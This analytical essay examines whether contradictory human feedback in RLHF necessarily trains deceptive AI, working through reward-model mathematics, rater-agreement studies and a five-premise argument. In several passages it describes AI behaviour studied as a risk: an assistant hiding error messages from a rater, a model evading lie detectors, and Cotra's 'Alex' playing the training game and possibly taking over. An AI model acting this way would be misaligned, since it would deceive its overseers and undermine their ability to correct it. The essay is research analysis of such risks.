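# Does Inconsistent Human Feedback Necessarily Train Deceptive AI?

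## How human judgments become a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. A language model writes two or more answers to the same request, a person picks the best one, and training makes answers of that kind more frequent. Developers use RLHF because most requests have no reference answer to check against. Nobody can write down a rule for a good summary, for example, but almost anyone can compare two summaries. The method became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and it remains a standard stage in training language models.

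Human judges contradict each other and sometimes themselves. Some argue that a system trained on their judgments has to learn to choose outputs for how they look to the judges rather than how good they are, when the two differ, because no honest behaviour could satisfy every judgment at once. Opponents answer that the usual mathematics treats contradictions as harmless noise, and that deception arises from things the judges fail to see. Both positions are claims about how training turns human judgments into a finished system.

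### From a pick to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one of their examples a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle ride to the beach the next day. Summary A, from a model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Summary B, from a model that had also trained on human picks, says that this is his first date, that he is cycling there and that he is a bit nervous. Suppose a rater compares the two and picks B. (A rater is a person, or sometimes a model, whose judgments of outputs go into training.)

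That pick becomes one entry in a dataset; the OpenAI team released 64,832 such comparisons. The next step is to fit a reward model to them. This is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, a score, for any post and summary. Nobody tells the reward model what number B deserves. The scores get their meaning from an assumption about how picks arise, the Bradley–Terry model:

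$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \sigma\big(r(B) - r(A)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B)-r(A))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If B scores one point higher than A, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, because adding ten points to every summary's score leaves the predictions unchanged.

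Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each pick is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. When B scores one point higher than A, the loss is 0.31 for a pick of B and 1.31 for a pick of A. Narrowing the gap reduces the loss on picks that go against the scores. If a hundred raters see this pair and 73 choose B, the total loss is lowest at a gap of ln(73/27), about 0.99. The 27 picks for A keep the gap from growing larger. Real datasets rarely contain a hundred verdicts on one pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence across similar texts.

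The same formula, as a claim about people, is called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often but not always, and that their errors get rarer as the difference in value grows. It therefore predicts some contradictions in their judgments.

### From a score to a policy

A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. In the example it is the summarising model itself, and the last stage of training shifts its probabilities towards summaries with high scores. Chasing the score alone tends to go badly, because the policy can drift into odd text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore add a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. Training then aims to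 maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where x is the post, y a summary, π the policy, π_ref the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. A summary that the policy writes ten times as often as the starting model did incurs a cost of β × ln 10, about 2.3β. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to the ones on which the reward model trained.

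The trade-off has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(reward / β), where β is the penalty weight, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. If A and B were the only possible summaries and B scored one point higher, B's share of the policy's output would depend on β and the starting probabilities as follows.

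| Penalty weight β | B's share, starting from 50% | B's share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

With β = 1 and a starting model that is equally likely to produce either summary, the policy happens to reproduce the raters' 73–27 split. With a weaker penalty, it produces the preferred summary nearly all the time, even though 27% of raters rejected it. So a policy trained this way generally does not match the split of opinion among its raters.

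Because the formula multiplies each output's starting probability, an output that starts at zero stays at zero. In the idealised solution, training can only amplify what the starting model already does occasionally. This limit is less strict in practice, because language models give almost any string of text some tiny probability, and actual training approaches the optimum through many small updates without quite reaching it.

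The formula also has no term for quality apart from the score, which is an estimate of what raters would pick. That estimate is often good enough. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" found that people preferred a small human-feedback model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-only model ten times its size. But the human-feedback models had also learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for them by about 5%, though people still preferred the largest model's summaries around 65% of the time. It is hard to say whether favoring longer summaries is a rating error, since they also cover more of the post.

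### Practice in 2026

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; September 2026 edition) still presents the three-stage recipe (imitation, reward model, reinforcement learning) as the standard form of RLHF, and reports that most implementations as of 2026 use the KL penalty. But RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages, and Lambert assigns it mainly to style and to preferences that are hard to quantify. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the picks in one step, usually under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes other stages that use automatic graders, where a program checks answers in mathematics and code, or a language model marks a response against a written list of criteria.

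Some teams collect no new judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing reward model for its RLHF stage and takes only the prompts, not the labels, from a public preference dataset. A team that reuses a reward model also inherits any contradictions in the human judgments behind it, and may know nothing about the raters.

### Kinds of inconsistency

Feedback is inconsistent when no single fixed ranking of the outputs could produce all of the judgments without error. Quite different things fit that description:

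- Random error: a rater who prefers B clicks on A by mistake. More generally, the error has nothing to do with the features of the output.
- Between-rater disagreement: one rater wants a summary short and picks A, another wants it complete and picks B.
- Within-rater inconsistency: the same rater picks B on Monday and A on Thursday, or changes sides when someone rewords the question.
- A preference cycle: a rater prefers A to B because it is shorter, B to some third summary C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it covers more.

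The cycle is unusual because no scores fit it even when each pick is deliberate and repeatable. r(A) would have to be above r(B), r(B) above r(C), and r(C) above r(A). The other categories overlap. A slip of the finger produces within-rater inconsistency, and it can also make two raters with identical tastes appear to disagree. Inconsistency remains even in careful work. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered questions in a chat room and monitored agreement throughout, but the raters still matched the researchers' picks only 77% of the time. The researchers matched each other 73% of the time. Figures like these do not separate slips from differences of taste.

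Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that inconsistency in human feedback is not all random error. People answer questions they have no opinion on, and they form preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, so "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. In two public datasets of human feedback, they found that the inconsistency tended in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random slips would mostly add scatter, so a shift of that size suggests that the inconsistent raters also leaned one way, though it does not show which majority was right.

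A systematic error is one that depends predictably on features of the output, such as its length or its flattery, and it can occur without any inconsistency. A rater who never opens the Reddit post and always picks the summary with more concrete detail is consistent, because a single ranking accounts for every pick. The reward model fits these picks easily, and its scores then favour detail whether or not the post contains it. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and retesting would not reveal the error. The rater who skips the post has a blind spot, which is a fact relevant to an output's quality that the rater does not observe or cannot check, and using more reliable raters would not fix it.

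### What counts as deception

Here, a behaviour counts as deceptive if it gives a rater a false belief and training reinforced it for that reason. This does not require a conscious plan. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition from earlier work, "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software while a human reads the log. If the installation fails but the assistant has redirected the error messages to a place where nobody will see them, the log looks clean because the errors are missing, though nothing in it is false. A rater who is not suspicious enough prefers that run to one with a visible error, so training makes the assistant redirect errors more often.

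The word "because" separates deception from error. Suppose a summary of the beach post says the couple have been together for three years, and a rater who skimmed the post believes it. If the policy misread the post, and a correct detail would have scored just as well, the rater's false belief did not raise the score and the summary is simply wrong. If the policy has learned to invent personal details because raters reward them without checking, the summary is deceptive, even if the wording is identical. The text alone therefore cannot show whether a false summary is deceptive. That depends on whether training would still have favoured the behaviour if the raters had known the truth.

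To tell a planned, strategic lie, a system would also have to represent the claim as false, anticipate what the rater will believe, and choose the claim to serve some aim. Lang and colleagues distinguish their weaker notion of deception from definitions in the literature that require intention, and from deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which a system convinces people that it shares their goals while it plans a later takeover. Finding that some kind of feedback trains deception in the weaker sense is not by itself evidence that the system has a plan.

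The definition refers to what the rater believes. Whether it still applies to a rater with incoherent preferences is a separate question, which the software example avoids. Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with one fixed set of values, who departs from them only through the random errors in the Boltzmann formula. The rater's main problem is not seeing the error message.

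## The argument from inconsistent feedback to deception

The argument that contradictory judgments make a trained system deceptive has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Human judgments of outputs contradict each other.
2. No fixed standard of quality reproduces those judgments.
3. A learner that fits them must therefore represent what raters will approve of, not what is good.
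4. A policy trained on that representation gains by managing appearances, which means choosing outputs for how they look to the rater where this differs from how good they are.
5. So the policy becomes deceptive.

No published text seems to state this whole argument. The list is reconstructed from what researchers have written about flawed human feedback, much of which concerns errors other than contradictions.

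### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 would be false if raters agreed with each other, and with themselves on a second viewing. That seems very unlikely, since even OpenAI's own researchers often disagreed about summaries. It matters more which judgments the contradictions affect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two summaries whose scores differ by 0.2 split raters about 55 to 45, and a policy that learns to write the slightly worse one does little harm. If people contradict themselves mainly on close calls like this, the premise is true but not very important. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed some majority verdicts on whether a prompt was harmful. This suggests that contradictions also affect more important questions, but those prompts may have been close calls too.

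Premise 2 depends on what "reproduces" means. If a standard has to match every pick, the premise follows from the definition of inconsistent feedback. But fixed scores plus random error can reproduce a 73–27 split. The argument works only if the judgments contain a pattern that fixed scores and random error leave out. A researcher could test this by fitting one model to the outputs alone and another that also includes who the rater was and how the question was worded. If the extra information does not improve predictions of new judgments, the premise fails in the sense required for the argument.

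The word "must" in premise 3 is the weakest point. A learner that cannot fit all the judgments can leave some unfitted. The reward model in the 73–27 example does this without modeling who made the 27 dissenting picks or why.

The premise is trivially true in one sense, because a reward model's score is designed to estimate what raters would pick. But this is equally true when raters never contradict themselves, so it cannot link inconsistency to deception. The premise supports the argument only if it means that the learner must store information about the raters, such as which errors they overlook, separately from information about quality. Researchers dispute whether learners do this. The premise would be false if a learner could fit contradictory judgments as well as any other learner without storing this information separately.

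Premise 4 requires an output that scores higher than the best honest answer despite being worse. Contradictory feedback does not guarantee that such an output exists. Suppose half the raters want the beach-date summary short and half want it complete, so that two accurate summaries, A and B, tie. Giving anyone a false impression would not raise the policy's score here.

A third summary, C, claims that the couple have been together for three years. If 80% of raters in each camp prefer C to either accurate summary, because the detail is vivid and they do not check it, C scores ln(80/20), about 1.39 points, above the others. With a penalty weight β of 0.2, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of C by 1,024. If the starting model wrote C 1% of the time, the trained policy writes it 91% of the time. If the raters do check the post and only 20% still prefer C, its share drops to about 0.001%. The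 raters disagree about length equally in both cases, so the difference comes from whether they check the post.

Training can also reward a model for managing appearances when the feedback is perfectly consistent. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines training with lie detectors, which flag possibly deceptive outputs, in some cases by reading a model's internal activity. The best detectors separate deceptive from honest outputs almost perfectly on material like their training data. But if a detector's results influence the training labels, the model might learn to evade the detector instead of becoming truthful. This risk doesn't depend on contradictory feedback, because a fixed detector always gives the same result for the same input.

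Premise 5 moves from managing appearances to deception, and that step requires the rater to hold a false belief. A policy might learn to use neat bullet points because raters like them, even where plain prose would serve the reader better. A rater who likes bullet points and gets them has not necessarily been fooled. A researcher could check by telling the raters the relevant facts and letting them choose again. If they still prefer the same output, the policy had learned their taste.

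### Necessary, default or more likely

People who accept the argument could draw conclusions of quite different strength from it:

- **Deception is necessary:** every policy trained on inconsistent feedback becomes deceptive.
- **Deception is the default:** ordinary training on such feedback produces deception unless developers take specific steps against it.
- **Deception becomes more likely:** inconsistency raises the chance or the amount of deception when everything else stays the same.

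If even one policy trained on contradictory judgments is honest, then inconsistent feedback does not necessarily train deception. The original pair of beach summaries provides an example. Both summaries are accurate, so the policy can favour the more popular one without giving anybody a false belief. This example has only two possible outputs, but a claim about every policy has to hold in simple cases too. A defender could reply that real language models choose among vast numbers of outputs, some of which will fool somebody. That may well be true, but it relies on what raters fail to notice, so the defender would no longer be claiming that contradictory feedback is enough by itself to produce deception.

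The toy case does not weaken the other two claims. Testing whether deception is the default would require counting how often it appears across many ordinary training runs and recording what the developers did to prevent it. A few models, whether honest or deceptive, would be weak evidence either way.

To test whether inconsistency makes deception more likely, researchers would need training runs that differ only in how much the judgments contradict each other, with the same prompts, penalty and blind spots. A correlation between messier feedback and deceptive models would not be enough, because hard tasks plausibly cause both more disagreement and more mistakes that nobody notices. Random errors also shrink the differences between scores, including the advantage of a deceptive output, so inconsistency could even make deception less likely.

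In an example from Lang and colleagues, a software assistant learns to hide error messages from a rater with one fixed set of values. Deception therefore does not require contradictory values, but they could still be sufficient for it, so the example does not refute any of these claims. It does provide a rival explanation. When a policy trained on messy human feedback turns out to be deceptive, the cause may be what the raters could not see rather than contradictions in their values.

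### Arguments from predictable errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. In item 20, which is close to premises 3 and 4, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their answers therefore predicts both these errors and the higher scores given to outputs that cause them. He adds in item 18 that a system can get a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who assign the reward.

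Neither item is about contradictions. Yudkowsky means systematic errors, which even a consistent rater can make, like the one who never opens the Reddit post. Random slips produce contradictions, but a policy cannot exploit them. Some contradictions are predictable, as when a rater changes their answer whenever someone rewords the question, and item 20 would cover those only because they are predictable.

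Yudkowsky also does not claim that inconsistent feedback necessarily trains deceptive AI. He thinks an AI that perfectly learned and maximised what its human operators reward would kill them. But he presents his list as problems that researchers are not on course to solve in practice, and he explicitly does not claim that any of them is impossible to solve in principle.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) gives a fuller account of how predictable errors could lead to deception. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, largely with human feedback, until it can do advanced scientific research. By then Alex understands that it is a machine learning model in training and knows a good deal about the psychology of the people who rate it. Because those people make systematic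 errors, deceiving them sometimes earns a higher reward. Alex can recognise when it would, and training pushes it to deceive them in those cases. Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible and knowingly disregards what people intended whenever following their intentions would lower its reward.

This is planned deception, and it doesn't require raters to contradict each other. In one of Cotra's examples, the Catholic Church trains an AI called Alex in the 1400s, and Alex discovers that the Earth goes round the sun. Alex would probably get more reward by lying about this or softening it. Raters who all shared the same false belief would consistently approve of the lie.

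Suppose instead that half of the raters accept the new astronomy. If Alex cannot tell which kind of rater it has, the true answer and the false one each win approval half the time, so lying no longer has an advantage. If Alex can tell, perhaps from how the question is phrased, it can give every rater the answer that rater already believes. That wins approval every time, twice as often as honesty would. So disagreement about facts can either remove the incentive to lie or create one, depending on whether the model can tell what its rater believes. Cotra's argument gives some reason to expect that very capable models would have this incentive, since she thinks they would know a lot about their raters.

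She considers several obvious fixes, such as hiring more thoughtful raters or constructing situations that tempt the model to misbehave and penalising it when it does. In her view these would change which tricks are rewarded without removing the incentive to use tricks. Straightforward honesty could at best score as well as playing the training game, and only if the training data contained no situation in which the model could realise that dishonesty would get more reward.

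That is a claim about which strategy earns the most reward, and training does not always find that strategy. Some people have suggested to Cotra that training might settle on honesty because it is simpler or more natural, even if it earns somewhat less reward. She is not persuaded, because she thinks it is risky to count on training powerful enough to produce such a capable model to still favour honesty when honesty predictably earns less. Whether deception is the default depends heavily on which view is right.

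Cotra predicts a takeover only as the default outcome. Her prediction assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to produce very capable systems, and that developers take only basic precautions. In the *Appendices* to the essay, she says she does not think a takeover is inevitable, though she expects that avoiding one would require switching to a different training strategy.

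### Arguments from contradictions

In *Thoughts on reward engineering*, Paul Christiano starts from inconsistent human judgments but does not conclude that they lead to deception. He thinks a person who has to assign numerical rewards to an AI system's actions has no hope of doing so in a globally consistent way. Suppose the judge wants to know how a cup of coffee would affect Alice's happiness. The judge could estimate how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtract. If each estimate can easily be ten points off, the error will hide a real effect of half a point.

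Christiano's partial remedy is to have the judge compare actions directly, which he hopes will make the errors smaller when the actions are similar. The judge supplies a function C(a, a′), which measures how much better action a is than action a′ and changes sign when they are swapped. Two agents each propose an action, and whatever one gains the other loses. At the equilibrium of this game, neither agent does anything unambiguously worse than another option it could think of. Christiano considers this a sensible guarantee even when the judge's preferences are not completely consistent. He classes inconsistency among the "relatively straightforward" problems of reward design and discusses agents that exploit flaws in their reward separately, in an appendix on harder problems.

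In a forum exchange about this proposal, one participant suggested studying whether an inconsistent judge would stop the two agents from reaching a desirable equilibrium quickly enough. Another replied that a system that encounters a cycle should flag it and ask the human to resolve it. The proposer answered that the agents would already have learned from the earlier rewards. If the latest judgment turned out to be correct, someone would have to rewind and repeat the training with corrected rewards, which is difficult with large models.

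That difficulty is smaller in the standard RLHF recipe, where developers store the comparisons and can correct them before training the policy. But they can spot a cycle directly only if someone has compared all three outputs with each other.

Stuart Armstrong, who also writes about AI alignment, has described human values as "contradictory, underdefined, changeable, and manipulable". *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* identifies manipulation as the danger. If people's future values depend on contingent facts, a sufficiently capable agent could change those facts, and with them the values it was supposed to serve. This differs from deception because a person whose values have shifted may not believe anything false.

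The blog post *Will Our Current Institutions Allow Aligned AIs to Survive?* comes closest to the strongest claim. It discusses contradictory demands on AI systems, such as being told to do no harm while also being used for military work. If developers penalise a model's refusals but leave the conflict in place, they may be selecting for models that stop objecting without resolving it. The post lists five possible outcomes: ignorance of the contradiction, rationalisation, compartmentalisation, concealment and strategic concealment. Only the last two involve hiding the contradiction from other people, so even here deception is one possibility among several. The contradictions are also between principles and the uses that institutions want, so raters could agree on every comparison and still enforce both.

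## Disagreement between raters and inconsistency within one rater

The first premise of the argument is that human judgments contradict each other. This can happen because people want different things, or because one person answers differently on different occasions. Suppose three raters rank three summaries of the same post:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
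| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and the majorities form a cycle. Yet each rater's own ranking is consistent and would be the same tomorrow.

A single rater can produce the same three verdicts. She may be tired by the third comparison, or the instructions may stress accuracy the first time and brevity the next. She may have no opinion about the summaries and click at random. Three random clicks have eight possible outcomes, and two of them form a cycle, so a rater who guesses produces a cycle only a quarter of the time. Otherwise her answers fit some ranking, so looking for cycles among three outputs misses most guessing.

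Nobody can tell disagreement between raters from inconsistency within one rater if each person judges each comparison only once. If a hundred people judge A against B and split 50–50, they could be two groups with firm preferences or a hundred people guessing. Either way, two raters chosen at random agree about half the time. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two cases, because people with firm preferences would repeat their choices and people guessing would repeat theirs only about half the time. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

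### How often raters agree

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, released in 2022, contains about 160,000 training comparisons of chatbot answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters 63% of the time, compared with 77% agreement in OpenAI's work on summaries. Guessing would give 50%. Wu also had 50 crowdworkers judge pairs from Anthropic's dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

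Figures like these depend on whether raters can declare a tie. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports a comparison of AI-generated research ideas in which two people gave the same verdict only 44% of the time. But they picked opposite ideas in only 10% of cases. In most of their disagreements, one person picked an idea and the other called a tie. If they had been forced to choose, some of those ties would have become opposite picks.

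Model judges often agree with each other more than people do. In the same comparison, two language models gave identical verdicts 82% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), models and three doctoral students judged 300 pairs of responses. The models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, again more often than the humans did. The models may share the same errors, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

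Retests of human raters are much rarer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier picks. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. Still, the researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially.

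Retests matter because raters with identical tastes can still disagree by mistake. Suppose all raters prefer the same answer but pick the other one 20% of the time by mistake. The chance that one rater makes the same pick twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and the chance that two different raters agree is the same. With slightly more errors, agreement could be as low as 63%.

Raters can also disagree with each other while each remains consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two model responses were. The correlation between different raters' scores was 0.688 for similarity of form and only 0.445 for similarity of meaning. Yet individual raters' scores were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. The raters seem to have had firm but different ideas of what counts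 as similar. Because they judged similarity rather than preference, the result doesn't show how stable preferences are.

### Why raters diverge

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement in language data, sorts the causes into three groups: the material, such as an ambiguous sentence; the task, such as vague instructions or a confusing interface; and the raters, including their backgrounds, preferences and mistakes. These causes interact, because people from different backgrounds may read the same ambiguous sentence differently. The survey also separates systematic from random variation, since a model can learn only the systematic part.

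Raters' reading behaviour provides some evidence about causes that their choices alone don't show. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the responses they compared and found that they tended to skip the later part. Raters who read less did not disagree more in this dataset. We would expect this if they all missed the same things, so high agreement doesn't show that raters read to the end.

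Another cause is that a rater may have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions months later. Many respondents apparently had no stable opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

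With a constructed preference, by contrast, the person weighs real considerations but forms the judgment on the spot. In 1971 experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher value on the one they had rejected. Their answers conflicted because the two ways of asking brought different features of the gambles to mind, not because they were clicking at random.

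This affects what a reward model should learn. Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to treat a rater who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A. A non-attitude, however, reflects no preference. If the rater's answer depends on which response appeared first, a reward model that learns the pattern is learning an effect of the interface.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

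Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two public datasets where the same person had rated similar material more than once. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, raters scored requests from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers used a language model to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. They compared ratings only for prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated an identical prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more.

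By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures call for caution. PRISM pairs were matched by prompt, and in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs the prompts or the responses were not identical, so some raters may have liked one answer better. The rate also depends on which pairs are included. It rises to 55% in a robustness check that applies the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of PRISM pairs.

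The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that four of the pairs differed in substance. For example, one prompt asks how a school records pupils' grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school holds. According to the definitions in the paper's appendix, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 of the 240 flagged cases, as the researchers expected. That leaves at most 134 cases, about 20% of all score pairs, that look like errors. The other three pairs are a cleaner test because their prompts ask for the same thing in different words. Raters' two scores for these pairs differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

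The strongest cases of instability are the 44 in PRISM where one person gave different scores to exactly the same prompt and response from the same model. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
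| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a remark about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They see this as support for their categories, but the support is weak because they based the classification partly on the type of content. The sample also contains only inconsistent ratings, so it cannot show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. A rater who consistently gives "Hello" a 50 may have no more of an opinion than one whose ratings swing between 10 and 100.

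Age, education, politics, personality measures and experience with toxic content did almost nothing to predict which PluriHarms raters would be inconsistent. Measured inconsistency varied more between topics than between people. Developers who want more consistent judgments may therefore gain more from reconsidering what they ask raters than from screening out certain kinds of rater.

### Choices that people do not recognise

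Wu's study of 50 crowdworkers tested how firmly people stick to a choice they have just made. Each participant compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. On some trials, participants then saw their chosen answer alone on a second page and had to give a reason for choosing it. Four times per person, the second page showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

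Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went unreported. Thirty-nine people never objected. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which linked the name to Venus. When shown the other answer instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, 87% of swaps went undetected.

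The 91% overstates how many people adopted the swapped choice. Only 21% of the written reasons drew on the answer shown on the page, while 34.5% described the one the participant had chosen. Another 35.5% were too vague to attribute to either. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the page showed the wrong answer, so anyone who noticed but didn't say so was counted as not detecting it. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Language models initially classified the reasons, and Wu checked the classifications.

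The study shows that many people will defend an answer they rejected a minute earlier. It also has no retest, so it does not show that they would choose differently if they saw the original pair again. Ordinary rating work involves no swaps and usually asks for no reasons, so the result does not mean that 91% of labels, or any other particular share, are wrong. It does weaken one common safeguard, because a fluent justification is poor evidence that a rater had a settled preference. Wu's other experiments corrupt labels on purpose to test how a reward model responds to bad data.

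### Why direction matters more than amount

A minority of raters who all err in the same direction can reverse a majority preference that would survive twice as many raters guessing at random. Suppose 55% of careful raters prefer an accurate summary and 45% prefer a vivid one that contains an invented detail. If 40% of all raters guess and the rest are careful, the accurate summary still wins, by 53% to 47%. But if 20% always pick the vivid summary and the rest are careful, the vivid one wins by 56% to 44%.

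The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms provide a real example. Ghafouri and colleagues report both how often individual raters changed their scores with the wording and how far the average score moved:

| Subject of the two prompts | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points | Difference between the average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 0.0 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 1.1 |
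| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 14.9 |

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on the app and the reactor. For the app, some raised their scores and others lowered them, so the changes nearly cancelled out. For the reactor, raters found one wording more harmful by 15 points on average, and one rater scored that wording 100 and the other 0. Adding more raters would make the estimate of the 15-point gap more precise but wouldn't shrink the gap.

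The same issue affects the comparison of more and less consistent raters in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variation in each person's scores within a harm topic, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation in that person's scores for random groups of prompts. People with below-median variation rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other raters did. The correlation between variation and average harm score was −0.65.

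The measure does not use repeated items, so high variation does not necessarily mean that a rater is unreliable. A careful rater who gives a mild story about teasing a cat 40 and a graphic one about torturing it 95 shows high variation, while someone who calls everything on a disturbing topic very harmful shows little. The gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who draw distinctions and people who do not, in which case removing the "inconsistent" raters could make the data worse. Most raters were also less variable than the random baseline, which suggests that their judgments had some structure. If high variation does mean unreliability, however, the unreliable raters lean towards permissiveness, and averaging will not remove their influence.

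The finding that filtering flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts has similar limits. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They also didn't test whether filtering improves the reward model, which they describe as an open question. The result shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, especially when each prompt has only five.

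High reliability in the overall result does not rule out a shared error. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about how chatbots place advertisements in their answers. When the researchers randomly split the data into halves, the two halves gave nearly the same results, with reliability of 0.966 without an advertising label and 0.975 with one, so random error had little effect on the overall preferences. But if every rater had overlooked the same misleading sentence, both halves would contain that mistake and the reliability would be just as high.

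Working conditions could push many raters in the same direction at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of judgments comes from raters in that state, and the state raises their chance of picking a validating response by δ, the overall preference for that response rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53–47. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the validating response's reward is then 0.12 higher than the other response's.

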